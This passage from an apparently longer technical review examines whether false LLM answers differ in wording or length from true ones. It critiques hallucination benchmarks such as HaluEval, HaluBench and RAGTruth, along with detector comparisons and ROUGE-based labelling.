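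The OpenBookQA correlations are a little stronger. Answers with more varied numerals were more often false (a correlation of −0.161), and answers with a higher type-token ratio were more often true (0.163). With 500 answers, the largest correlation produced by chance would typically be about 0.12, so these links may be real. The numeral measure would detect false answers with an AUROC of about 0.60, well short of what a useful detector needs.

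The strongest features also differ between the datasets. Seven of the top ten for TruthfulQA concern adjectives, while the top eight for OpenBookQA concern verbs, word length and the type-token ratio. No feature appears in both lists, though at least some should if false answers had a common style.

In the paper, the four models' answers also had very similar distributions on most of the 220 features, although Davinci has about 500 times as many parameters as Ada. The share of false answers to these questions rose from 69% for Ada to 77% for Davinci without any obvious change in how the models wrote.

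### The claim that models are 34% more confident when wrong

A more common belief is that models sound especially confident when they are wrong. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes inaccurate answers "cloaked in polished, hyper-confident language". That may well be accurate, but correct answers usually have the same tone, so one would have to count confident words in both to find a difference.

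One widely repeated statistic seems to show that confident wording gives errors away. In *Your AI Sounds Most Confident Right Before It's Wrong*, a post on a site for software developers, Yaseen claims that models are 34% more likely to use phrases such as "definitely" and "without question" when they are wrong. The post gives no source for the figure and doesn't specify the models, the questions or the number of answers. It also contradicts itself, because it later describes models making false claims "with no change in tone whatsoever".

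Other versions of the claim credit MIT, but no MIT study with this result is known. MIT researchers have studied confident errors in a different sense, where "confident" means that a model gives the same answer consistently, whether or not it uses words like "definitely". MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident LLMs* explains that a model can give the same answer every time it is asked and still be wrong, so the researchers developed a measure of another kind of uncertainty.

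Even if the 34% figure were right, it would have little practical use. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are false. If false answers were 34% more likely than true ones to contain a confident phrase, then 13% of the answers with such a phrase would be false, and a reader who distrusted all of them would be wrong 87% of the time.

The way researchers define hallucination can also make errors seem more confidently worded than they are. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as instances where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". Errors collected under this definition will all be confidently worded, because a wrong answer that begins "I'm not sure, but" does not qualify. A fair comparison of the wording of true and false answers has to include hedged errors too.

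### Wrong explanations by newer models

Better evidence about hedging comes from *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models analyse school lessons. It used 63 transcripts of mathematics lessons in which trained educators had already labelled the teacher's use of six "talk moves". These include restating (repeating a student's words exactly), revoicing (paraphrasing them), pressing students for their reasoning, and getting students to relate to a classmate's idea.

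The researchers gave the same task to GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Whenever a model labeled a talk move, it also had to write a short explanation. This produced 30,300 labels with explanations. The researchers counted a label as correct if it matched the educators' label. The errors are natural, since the task was to label the lessons correctly, but they are all false alarms because a model that missed a talk move wrote no explanation.

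Ahtisham and colleagues then tried to predict from each explanation whether the label was correct. They turned the explanations into word counts, weighting rare words more heavily, and used these to train a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on the answer. Adding pairs and triples of words made almost no difference, so the prediction depends on which words an explanation contains and hardly on their order.

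The random forest correctly classified 81.1% of the 6,110 explanations in the test set. Its other published scores imply that about 54% of the labels were correct, so always guessing "correct" would be right 54% of the time. The random forest beats that constant guess by 27 percentage points, whereas the GPT-3 detectors barely matched it. The random forest would catch roughly 2,140 of 2,810 errors and wrongly flag about 480 correct labels.

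### Why the detector works

Part of the detector's success comes from the content of the explanations. In one error, a model labelled a teacher's remark as restating and explained that the teacher "repeats a key part for clarification, changing the words". Restating means repeating the words exactly, so the explanation contradicts the label. Ahtisham and colleagues found that "verbatim" and "exactly" signal a correct restating label, while "clarify" and "rephrase" signal a wrong one. A detector that learns this is applying the definition of restating, much as a human checker would. Such words are useful for checking labels but would not help to identify a false answer about history or medicine.

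The detector may also be using the talk move the model chose. An explanation usually reveals that label, and some labels are probably wrong more often than others, so the detector could do better than chance by learning which ones are. Ahtisham and colleagues compare the random forest with four other classifiers that read the explanations, but not with a simple rule that uses only the label, so it is unclear how much the wording of the explanations adds.

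How the researchers split the data could also raise the score. The 30,300 explanations concern about 10,500 teachers' remarks, so most remarks have explanations from several models. The researchers divided the explanations at random, balancing only the shares of correct and incorrect labels. GPT-5's explanation of a remark could therefore be in the training data while o3's explanation of the same remark was in the test data. If both models made the same mistake, the detector could recognise words specific to that remark. Putting all the explanations of a lesson in either the training data or the test data would prevent this.

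### Hedges, causal words and "thinking"

To examine style more directly, Ahtisham and colleagues counted four categories of words with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program with standard word lists:

- *Tentative words*, such as "might" and "could", were more common in wrong explanations.
- *Insight words*, such as "think" and "know", were also more common in wrong explanations.
- *Causal words*, such as "because" and "therefore", were more common in correct ones, at 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12.
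- *Contrast words*, such as "but" and "however", showed no significant difference, at 1.63 per 100 words in correct explanations and 1.74 in wrong ones.

Causal words are 50% more frequent in correct explanations, but they are so rare that they are almost useless for judging any one explanation. At 20 words per explanation, about one correct explanation in 28 would contain a causal word, compared with one wrong explanation in 42. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.015), but if the test covered all 30,300 explanations, the effect size is only about 0.03.

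Hedging seems to have a stronger link with errors. According to the abstract, tentative language is five times as likely in faulty explanations as in correct ones, and insight words are twice as likely. But hedging could still be a poor detector of errors if hedges are rare. For example, if 1% of correct explanations and 5% of wrong ones contained a hedge, a program that looked for hedges would miss 95% of the errors.

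Ahtisham and colleagues' main example only weakly supports their interpretation of the hedges as signs that the model was unsure. In it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation describes a teacher clarifying why a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". The word "might" is part of the teacher's point about the floating object, and the explanation's claim that the teacher rephrases the question has no hedge. This wrong explanation also contains "because", which is supposed to mark correct ones. Another of their sample errors describes a teacher suggesting that "dis" might mean "wrong", and the uncertainty again comes from the lesson.

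The insight words have the same problem. The researchers describe them as a performance in which a model without a clear argument talks about its own thinking. But in their example, where a model wrongly applies the label for pressing students to reason, the explanation mentions an exercise about the students' "thinking". Explanations of classroom talk often have to mention what students think, know or understand. A model may use these words more when it mistakes an ordinary question for a request for reasoning. The words would then indicate a typical mistake about lessons rather than a general habit of models that are wrong.

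A better test would count only hedges about the model's own judgement and compare correct and wrong explanations for the same talk move. If a difference remained, it would be good evidence that these models hedge more when they are wrong. This is plausible because the prompt asked them to justify their labels, which leaves more room for doubt than a one-word answer does.

The study also bears indirectly on the 34% claim. Ahtisham and colleagues describe correct explanations as more confident because they contain fewer tentative words, but they did not count words such as "definitely". Their result is still hard to reconcile with the popular claim, as it suggests that a model's wording becomes less confident when it is wrong. Both could be true if models hedge some errors and overstate others, but then neither hedges nor certainty words would be reliable signs of error on their own.

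### Carrying the signals over to new material

A sign of falsehood would be most useful if a detector that learned it from one set of answers could apply it to new questions or a new model. The GPT-3 detectors failed when the dataset changed, and their apparent success with new models is what we would expect if they gave the same verdict every time.

Ahtisham and colleagues did not test their detector on another dataset. They note that some of the vocabulary it learned may be specific to mathematics lessons, and that a different prompt could change how models express doubt. But their results for individual talk moves give some idea of how widely the signals apply. These results are F1 scores, which combine the share of correct labels that the detector identifies with the share of its "correct" verdicts that are right. A perfect detector scores 1.

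The general detector, trained on all six talk moves, had an F1 of 0.83 overall but only 0.15 on labels for getting students to relate to a classmate's idea, so what it had learned from the other moves was almost no help there. A detector trained only on this move reached 0.46, mainly by relying on words such as "classmate" and "peer". That is still low, because calling every label correct would score the same if only 30% of them were. Detectors trained only on pressing for accuracy or only on restating did better (0.86 and 0.78). For those moves, the explanations of correct labels often contain words close to the definition, such as "precise" and "verbatim".

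The detector also performed differently across models, with an F1 above 0.85 for GPT-5 and o3 but 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that wrong explanations become harder to recognise as models write more fluently. Differences in how often the models were correct could produce the same pattern, because even a detector that always guesses "correct" gets a higher F1 when more of a model's labels are correct. Its F1 would be 0.75 if 60% of the labels were correct and 0.85 if 74% were. A fair comparison would require the AUROC for each model.

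A fair test of whether the detector transfers to a new model would train it on three of the models and test it on the fourth. Ahtisham and colleagues do not report doing this. Success would show that several models share the signals, but all four would still be explaining the same lessons with the same six definitions. Neither study has shown that a difference in wording between true and false outputs carries over from one dataset to another.

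## Differences created by the way test sets are built

A detector can succeed on a test set without having learned anything about falsehood. If one author writes all the true answers and another writes all the false ones, any consistent difference between their writing styles will look like a difference between truth and falsehood. In HaluEval, a popular test set with this flaw, the false answers to short factual questions are almost five times as long as the true ones. A 2026 comparison of 22 detection methods concluded that such flaws account for much of the field's reported progress. Its criticism of HaluEval is correct, but its strongest positive result comes from HaluBench, which has the same flaw.

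### How HaluEval was built

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,000 pairs of true and false texts for each of three tasks: answering questions, continuing conversations and summarising news. (The conversations are the ones in which Sui and colleagues found almost no difference in story-likeness.) The questions, background passages and right answers for the first task come from HotpotQA, a question set based on Wikipedia. ChatGPT wrote a false answer to each question.

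The prompt told ChatGPT to act as a "hallucination answer generator" and to write answers that sound plausible but are wrong. It described four ways to do so: contradict the passage, misunderstand the question, answer at the wrong level of detail, or draw a conclusion that the passage does not support. In one example, the question asks which highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the false one is U.S. Highway 70.

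ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, one after reading the whole prompt at once and one after receiving it in stages. It then picked the better of the two. Li and colleagues added this step to keep the false answers that would be hardest to recognise.

The true and false answers in each pair have different authors, and only the false one was deliberately written to be wrong. A measured difference between them could therefore come from truth, authorship or intent.

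HaluEval also has a part with natural errors. Li and colleagues collected ChatGPT's ordinary responses to 5,000 user requests, choosing requests for which its three attempts were least similar. Human labellers found hallucinations in 977 responses (19.5%), counting unverifiable and irrelevant content as well as factual errors. This part is much better suited to comparing false text with true text, because the same model wrote both the hallucinated responses and the others under the same instructions.

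### The length gap

Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, considered HaluEval for their own benchmark and rejected it. They found that its false answers to questions averaged 66 characters and its correct answers 14. Of the correct answers, 90% had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. A program that labeled answers of 25 or more characters false and shorter ones correct would therefore be right 92.5% of the time on an equal mix of false and correct answers.

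The right answers existed before ChatGPT wrote anything, because Li and colleagues' prompt includes them in the input. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), which reused the data, also gives HotpotQA as the source of the right answers. Friel and Sanyal are therefore mistaken when they describe these answers as ordinary ChatGPT output.

The source of the true answers helps to explain the gap, because models tend to write more than the people who compile reference answers, as in the Llama 2 Chat examples. One question is about which city two skyscrapers stand in, and according to the passage both are in New York City. The false answer, "750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are located in Albany, New York.", has 67 characters, while "New York City" has 13. ChatGPT might well have written an equally long sentence if it had tried to answer correctly.

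The prompt also widened the gap by allowing a false answer to have "about 5 more words" than the right one. The average difference of 52 characters is closer to eight or nine words, so ChatGPT often seems to have exceeded that limit. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) treats the longer false answers in HaluEval as evidence of a fundamental link between verbosity and hallucination. Those answers can't support that conclusion, even if natural errors also turn out to be longer.

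In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in length between true and false answers in a set of 10,000 from HaluEval. Word count alone distinguished true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.970. To remove the difference, they kept equal numbers of true and false answers at every length, which left only 1,108. If they kept as many as possible, the best rule based on word count would misjudge 554 of the original 10,000 answers, for an accuracy of 94.5%.

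### What a detector learns from these pairs

Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on all three HaluEval tasks. Its F1 score on question answering was 0.97. When they removed the background passage and left only the question and answer, the score was still 0.96. They suggest that the false answers contain names and numbers that look implausible even without the passage. Length is a simpler explanation, since it alone separates true answers from false ones almost perfectly.

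Removing the source lowered the classifier's score slightly on conversations (from 0.82 to 0.79) and much more on summaries (from 0.96 to 0.73), so the classifier had learned to compare summaries with their articles. But when Chundru and Biswas applied it to scientific claims paired with research abstracts, its AUROC was 0.515, barely better than guessing.

Chundru and Biswas also used the HaluEval pairs to train a small language model to prefer the true texts. The classifier rated 85.5% of that model's outputs as hallucinated before this training and 37.7% afterwards. They acknowledge that the training and the evaluation share a source. On the question-answering part, the length gap makes this a serious weakness, because the model could have improved its score just by giving shorter answers.

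### Differences between good and bad writers

A test set can also create a difference by mixing models of very different quality. SummEval, an older collection of news summaries, includes output from 24 models. Friel and Sanyal found that many of its errors come from a few models that could barely write, one of which produced the phrase "the foxes host the foxes at west brom in sunday".

On SummEval, perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, predicted people's ratings of accuracy about as well as purpose-built detectors did. GPTScore, a detector based on perplexity, did equally well, but it did so by recognising incoherent writing. On four sets of answers from newer OpenAI models, its average AUROC was only 0.524, where 0.5 is chance.

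Friel and Sanyal noticed that, in a set of model-written biographies, some of the accurate ones were Wikipedia pages that the model had memorised word for word. Such text is unusually predictable to a language model, so a detector that uses perplexity could appear to separate true from false when it was separating memorised text from original text.

### The PARALLAX comparison

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, May 2026) tests 22 detection methods to measure how much of the reported progress in detection comes from flaws like these. It uses six datasets and twelve open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. It applies all 22 methods only to Llama-3.3-70B, and tests the other eleven models with a few methods on two of the datasets.

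Most of the methods use a model's activations. Others use the probabilities it assigns to words, ask it whether an answer is right, or compare repeated answers. The probes SAPLMA and DRIFT did best overall. SAPLMA, from 2023, uses the activations at the last token of an answer, while DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own method, uses the changes in activations between layers.

One study divides its six datasets into two groups. In the four it calls teacher-forced, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer. The study attributes this format to HaluEval itself, but the main HaluEval test by Li and colleagues shows a model only one answer at a time. It calls the other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, live-generated, meaning that a model answered freely and someone labelled the result later.

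One study used a program that sees only the text of the answers as a control. When a detector's AUROC was less than 0.05 above the control's, the study attributed the detector's success to differences in wording.

| Dataset | Text control | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Legal cases | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| MedHallu (medical) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
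| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | none | 0.47 | 0.46 |

On HaluEval, two methods scored 1.00, but the text control scored 0.98. Hussain and Kantarcioglu then reran DRIFT with answers that the model wrote itself, and its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This is their most convincing evidence, because the questions come from the same dataset and the main change is who wrote the answers. *CHORD* (2026), a paper on another detector, also has the model answer HaluEval's questions itself. The model never receives ChatGPT's false answer, which is used only to help evaluate the result.

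Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. They conclude that most established detectors perform near chance once the flaws are controlled for. They name SAPLMA and DRIFT as the consistent exceptions because of their results on HaluBench.

### Problems with the text control

Hussain and Kantarcioglu define the control's score as

s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref)),

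where r_hal is the false answer and r_ref is the reference answer. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts, with more weight on rare words. The cosine is 1 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common.

This formula gives one number for each pair of answers, but an AUROC needs a separate score for each answer. If both answers in a pair received the pair's number, the true and false groups would have the same set of scores and the AUROC would be 0.5. The appendices don't explain how a single answer gets its score.

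The control may compare each answer with the reference. Every right answer would then match itself perfectly, so the control would in effect be using the correct answers. But it should then score close to 1.0 on every dataset of this kind, and it scored only 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The control's figures are therefore hard to interpret. The conclusion about HaluEval still holds, because Volodichev and colleagues found nearly the same result with a plain word count.

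The paper also reports the control's result on the live-generated datasets inconsistently, which is a bigger problem. A diagram shows about 0.50 for both, which would mean that false answers can't be told from true ones by their text. But the results table shows 0.77 for HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth, where the formula can't be applied because the answers don't come in pairs.

Other figures in the paper conflict. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in a later one. The claim that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth does not match the main table, which includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. The 0.78 is the score for a method that measures how much a model's activations vary across ten sampled answers. If that score is correct, at least one method worked well on RAGTruth.

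### Where HaluBench's false answers come from

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluBench as freely generated answers that an automated judge then labelled. Ravi and colleagues, who built it, describe something quite different. Its 14,900 answers have three sources:

- 10,000 come from HaluEval's question-answering part, with ChatGPT's deliberate falsehoods on one side and HotpotQA's reference answers on the other.
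- 4,000 come from four question sets on finance, medicine, COVID-19 and reading comprehension. Half are reference answers, and half are reference answers that GPT-4o edited to make them wrong.
- 900 come from RAGTruth, and 160 of these contain natural errors.

If half of the HaluEval answers are false, HaluBench has about 7,160 false answers, and only 2% of them are natural errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a sample with 250 false answers. A random sample of that size would contain about six natural errors, so the AUROC of 0.91 is almost no evidence of how well the probes detect such errors.

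The probes also seem to have been applied to answers that their own models did not write. HaluBench's labels apply only to the answers published with it, so they would be meaningless for new answers by Llama. The similar results across models support this interpretation. DRIFT's AUROC was 0.90 for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and 0.92 for Llama with 70 billion. Scores this close would be odd if each probe were detecting its own model's uncertainty, but not if the signal is in texts that all the models share.

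SAPLMA scored 0.54 on HaluEval but 0.91 on HaluBench, even though two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval. The scores probably differ because the prompt in the HaluEval test contained both answers, while each HaluBench item has only one, so a probe can use the answer's length as a clue. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not test the probes on answers of equal length.

### Detection after matching for length

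Volodichev and colleagues ran such a test with their own detectors. They gave small language models each passage, question and answer, and trained classifiers on the resulting activations. They compared these classifiers with simpler ones that used only the answer. The table shows the AUROCs, where the activations come from an 8-billion-parameter model.

| What the detector uses | HaluBench as published | HaluBench with HaluEval lengths matched | RAGTruth questions |
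|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the answer | 0.727 | 0.580 | 0.702 |
| Wording of the answer | 0.842 | 0.663 | 0.726 |
| Activations after reading passage, question and answer | not reported | 0.846 | 0.862 |

Matching the lengths of true and false answers removed much of the signal in the answer alone. Detection from the model's activations still worked well, and adding information about its attention raised the AUROC to 0.881. Detectors can therefore recognise HaluBench's false answers by more than their length. But ChatGPT and GPT-4o wrote most of these falsehoods on request, and the detector can check them against the passage.

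The results for RAGTruth are more relevant to natural errors. The dataset consists of ordinary answers by language models that were given source documents. People marked the words that the documents did not support, whether or not they were false. Word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.702. Using the full wording of the answer raised this only to 0.726, a difference well within the margin of error, so the wording added almost no information beyond length.

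The activations reached 0.862 on RAGTruth, which contradicts Hussain and Kantarcioglu's claim that no method beats chance there. Among other differences between the two tests, Volodichev and colleagues used only the question-answering part and trained on 3,921 answers, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu had 500 answers in total and held out 100 for testing, 31 of them false. A weak signal would be easy to miss in such a small sample, because random guessing on those 100 answers would often give an AUROC anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62.

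### Edited answers can also hide a difference

GPT-4o's edits for HaluBench avoid some of HaluEval's problems. GPT-4o was asked how to change a right answer "subtly such that it would be wrong", so the false version should keep most of the original's wording and length. The edited answers are therefore a good test of whether a detector checks facts, but they will not show whether natural errors tend to be longer, vaguer or more elaborate than true answers.

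Researchers still build test sets this way for practical reasons. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, note that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label, and vary between models. They built their own test set of about 42,000 pairs by having language models insert errors into accurate texts and records of AI agents' work. They therefore know where each error is and can test whether a detector locates and corrects it. However, the pairs can't show what errors look like when a model makes them unprompted.

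### How to audit a dataset

Three checks would have exposed most of these problems.

1. *Find out who wrote each side.* The paper that introduced the dataset usually says so, and the prompt is worth reading if a model wrote any of the text. For a comparison of true and false outputs, the same model should have written both while trying to answer correctly. HaluEval's question-answering pairs fail this check, as do nearly all of HaluBench's false answers.
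2. *Compare lengths by label.* Averages are a good start, but the AUROC of the word count is more informative because it shows how much the two groups overlap. If it is far from 0.5, the comparison should be repeated on true and false answers of equal length.
3. *Train a classifier on the answers alone, without the question or any source.* As with the lesson transcripts, answers to the same question or about the same passage should stay on one side of the split between training and test data. Volodichev and colleagues also kept passages together if they shared at least 30% of their five-word sequences.

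A high score on the third check does not prove that a test set is flawed, since natural errors may really differ from true answers. The first check helps distinguish the two cases. On RAGTruth, both the true and false answers come from models that were trying to answer correctly, so the modest AUROC of 0.726 may reflect a real tendency of errors, or of the questions that lead to them. On HaluBench, the 0.842 mostly reflects who wrote each answer. It is also a better baseline than 0.5 for judging detectors on that dataset, and the probes' 0.91 improves on it by about 0.07.

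## Are false answers longer?

False answers are usually longer. In a 2025 study of two small models, the false answer was longer in about two of every three pairs of one false and one true answer. The extra length may come from wordiness, but a longer answer may also contain more claims, and so more chances to be wrong, or respond to a harder task. Some studies also count refusals and long-winded correct answers as false. The best evidence for a difference in style covers only short answers, which models tend to pad when they are unsure.

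Test sets of deliberately written falsehoods can't show whether false answers are longer in general. Like HaluEval, the financial test set in *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) has much longer false answers (76.5 words on average, versus 35.0 for true ones), but the gap may come from how its builders produced the pairs.

### Length as a detector

*The Illusion of Progress* uses natural errors from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which answered about 11,600 questions from three sets: NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, asked here without the passages). The prompt contained an instruction to answer as briefly as possible and five examples, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each answer with a reference answer and labelled it correct, incorrect or a refusal.

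The researchers then tested how well various scores separated false answers from true ones. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three question sets.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

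Eigenscore measures how much a model's activations vary across repeated answers. On Mistral's answers, length alone did as well as Eigenscore and better than perplexity. Semantic entropy did better than length for both models. Without the five examples, the AUROC of length fell to about 0.64 for both models, while semantic entropy scored 0.760 and 0.712.

Each model wrote both its true and its false answers, so differences between writers can't explain the gap, but differences between questions could. The average length of ten answers is a property of the question, so its success in predicting false answers shows only that models more often answer wrongly when a question draws long answers. The researchers could have compared right and wrong answers to the same question if they had labelled all ten samples, but they labelled only one answer per question.

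### Marking schemes that penalise long answers

Many earlier studies labelled answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. The score combines the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer with the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. If the reference is a single word and an answer of *n* words contains it once, the score is 2/(*n* + 1).

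*The Illusion of Progress* gives an example in which a model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model answered in a 12-word sentence that named Jane Austen and gave 1813 as the year of publication. This answer scores 2/13, or 0.15. Researchers commonly treat any score below 0.3 as a hallucination, so this accurate answer counts as false. With a one-word reference, every correct answer of six words or more scores below 0.3.

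ROUGE labels make length look like an excellent detector of false answers. When Mistral answered NQ-Open questions without examples in the prompt, length had an AUROC of 0.934 with ROUGE labels and 0.634 with labels from GPT-4o-mini.

The paper demonstrates the problem by duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers. On NQ-Open, one extra copy raised a detector's AUROC under ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.935, and four copies raised it to 0.964, although no fact had changed. (The paper does not name the detector, but the starting scores on two of the three question sets match those of perplexity.) Under the ROUGE formula, a correct three-word answer to a question with a one-word reference scores 0.50 and passes, but the same answer written twice scores 0.29 and fails. Repetition therefore ties the labels more closely to length, and any detector that also responds to length appears to improve.

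Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) analysed this effect mathematically in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Random labelling mistakes pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 but don't change the order of the detectors. For example, if 10% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 will appear to have 0.74. But if the labelling mistakes and the detector both depend on length, the AUROC can be too high or too low, and a worse detector can rank above a better one.

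Many detectors depend on answer length. One common score is the probability of the whole answer, the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a ten-token answer 0.35, so the longer one looks more doubtful even though each of its tokens was just as probable. *The Illusion of Progress* finds that Eigenscore correlates with length at 0.826 for Llama and 0.894 for Mistral. Semantic entropy's correlations are lower, at 0.436 and 0.631.

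If wrong answers are both longer and less certain, even a good detector's scores will correlate with length, so such a correlation isn't always a fault. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests for this with a score based on a model's confidence in the first token of its answer. On the question set PopQA, the correlation between confidence and length ranged from −0.13 to −0.16 across three models. Controlling for whether the answers were correct nearly eliminated it (−0.02 to −0.04). On TriviaQA, part of the correlation remained.

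This defence does not work for Eigenscore. Eigenscore and length each have an AUROC of about 0.69 on Mistral's answers. If they were correlated only because both are related to correctness, and half the answers were false, their correlation would be about 0.11, but it is 0.894. Eigenscore must therefore vary with length, or with something closely tied to it, within both the true and the false answers.

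Santilli and colleagues also provide the clearest contrary result. They tested four models on four question sets, including the three above. Length was competitive with established detectors when word overlap determined correctness, but it ranked last when a language model judged correctness. The instructions may explain part of the disagreement, because they asked the models for "a single brief but complete sentence". Lengths vary less when every answer is a sentence than when a correct answer can be one word and almost any departure from the format makes an answer longer.

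Grading errors can also hide a real difference in length. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that a model searching for errors caught them less often in longer answers. If graders miss more errors in long answers, some long false answers will be counted as true.

### Refusals counted as errors

GPT-4o-mini's labels don't have ROUGE's bias, but the researchers then counted refusals as hallucinations. The refusal "I don't have enough information to answer this question" has nine words, while a correct answer to a trivia question often has one or two. Some of the gap in length could therefore come from answers that express uncertainty.

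The refusal counts in the paper's appendix show how much refusals could matter. In the test with five examples, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions and answered 29.2% correctly. That leaves about 2,556 "false" answers, of which 27% are refusals. The share is the same on SQuAD but 8% on TriviaQA. Mistral refused much less often, and refusals make up 1% to 7% of its false answers.

The AUROC for the whole false group is an average of the AUROCs for refusals and for real errors, weighted by their shares. In the most extreme case, every refusal is longer than every correct answer, so the refusals have an AUROC of 1. For Llama on NQ-Open, the AUROC of length is 0.686, so

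0.686 = 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × *x*,

where *x* is the AUROC for real errors. This gives *x* = 0.57. The same calculation for all three question sets lowers Llama's average from 0.671 to 0.58, which is a weak signal. Mistral's average falls only from 0.693 to 0.68.

Refusals could therefore account for about half of Llama's advantage over guessing but almost none of Mistral's. These are upper limits because some refusals are probably short. The paper does not report the comparison without refusals, and nobody else appears to have published one for these answers.

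Researchers can separate refusals from errors. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, rejected one automatic judge because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. The study instead used one model to flag suspicious answers and another, GPT-5, to sort them into contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions, refusals and unclear cases. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations.

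This sorting matters more for models that abstain often, such as gpt-5-thinking-mini in the SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues. The length of such a model's refusals could almost entirely determine the result.

### More claims, more chances to be wrong

Longer answers would be false more often even if models wrote true and false claims in exactly the same way. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error is

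1 − 0.95^*n*.

Suppose an answer counts as false if any of its claims is false, and each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false. An answer with two claims then has about a 10% chance of being false, and an answer with ten has about a 40% chance. If half of a model's answers contain two claims and half contain ten, 80% of the false answers will have ten claims, compared with 40% of the true ones. False answers will average 8.4 claims and true ones 5.2. The number of claims will predict falsehood with an AUROC of 0.70, about the same as length did in the tests above, even if true and false answers are written in the same style.

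The effect matters most for paragraphs and reports, and less for trivia answers of a word or two, where a longer answer often makes no additional claim.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that one 13-billion-parameter model's longer responses were more likely to contain a hallucination. On RAGTruth, where people marked unsupported content in model-written answers, the share of the model's responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. A constant error rate per claim would produce this increase if the longest responses had about six times as many claims as the shortest. The study did not find that uncertainty scores consistently depended on length.

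OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives separate figures for claims and whole responses.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The figures for gpt-5-thinking imply about 7.5 claims per response. If errors were independent, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one. The reported share is 4.8%, mainly because it leaves out minor errors. How strongly length predicts falsehood therefore depends on whether a small mistake makes a whole response "false".

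The models o3 and GPT-4o have almost the same error rate per claim, but o3 makes more claims, and slightly more of its responses contain a major error. OpenAI noted the same effect in its report on o3, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. On questions about people, o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones.

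The number of claims in a response is a poor guide to whether it contains errors when the models being compared differ in accuracy. GPT-5-thinking makes more claims per response than gpt-5-main, but its responses contain a major error less than half as often.

### Error rates per claim

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested whether individual claims become less reliable in longer answers. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. Their program split each biography into single facts and checked these against Wikipedia, then searched Google for any that Wikipedia did not support. Its results matched those of human checkers on 89% of 786 sampled facts.

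The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. In a second task, with 140 subjects such as the Hendra virus, the share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The subjects were the same at every length, so the decline can't be due to harder subjects in the longer answers.

For the biographies, the error rate per fact rose from 5.5% to 9.5%, a factor of 1.7. If a 500-word biography contains five times as many facts as a 100-word one, it will contain almost nine times as many errors, mostly because it has more facts.

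The researchers then tested three explanations for the higher error rate:

- *Errors lead to more errors.* They changed a correct detail in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. The share of supported facts in the rest of the biography hardly changed (91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence).
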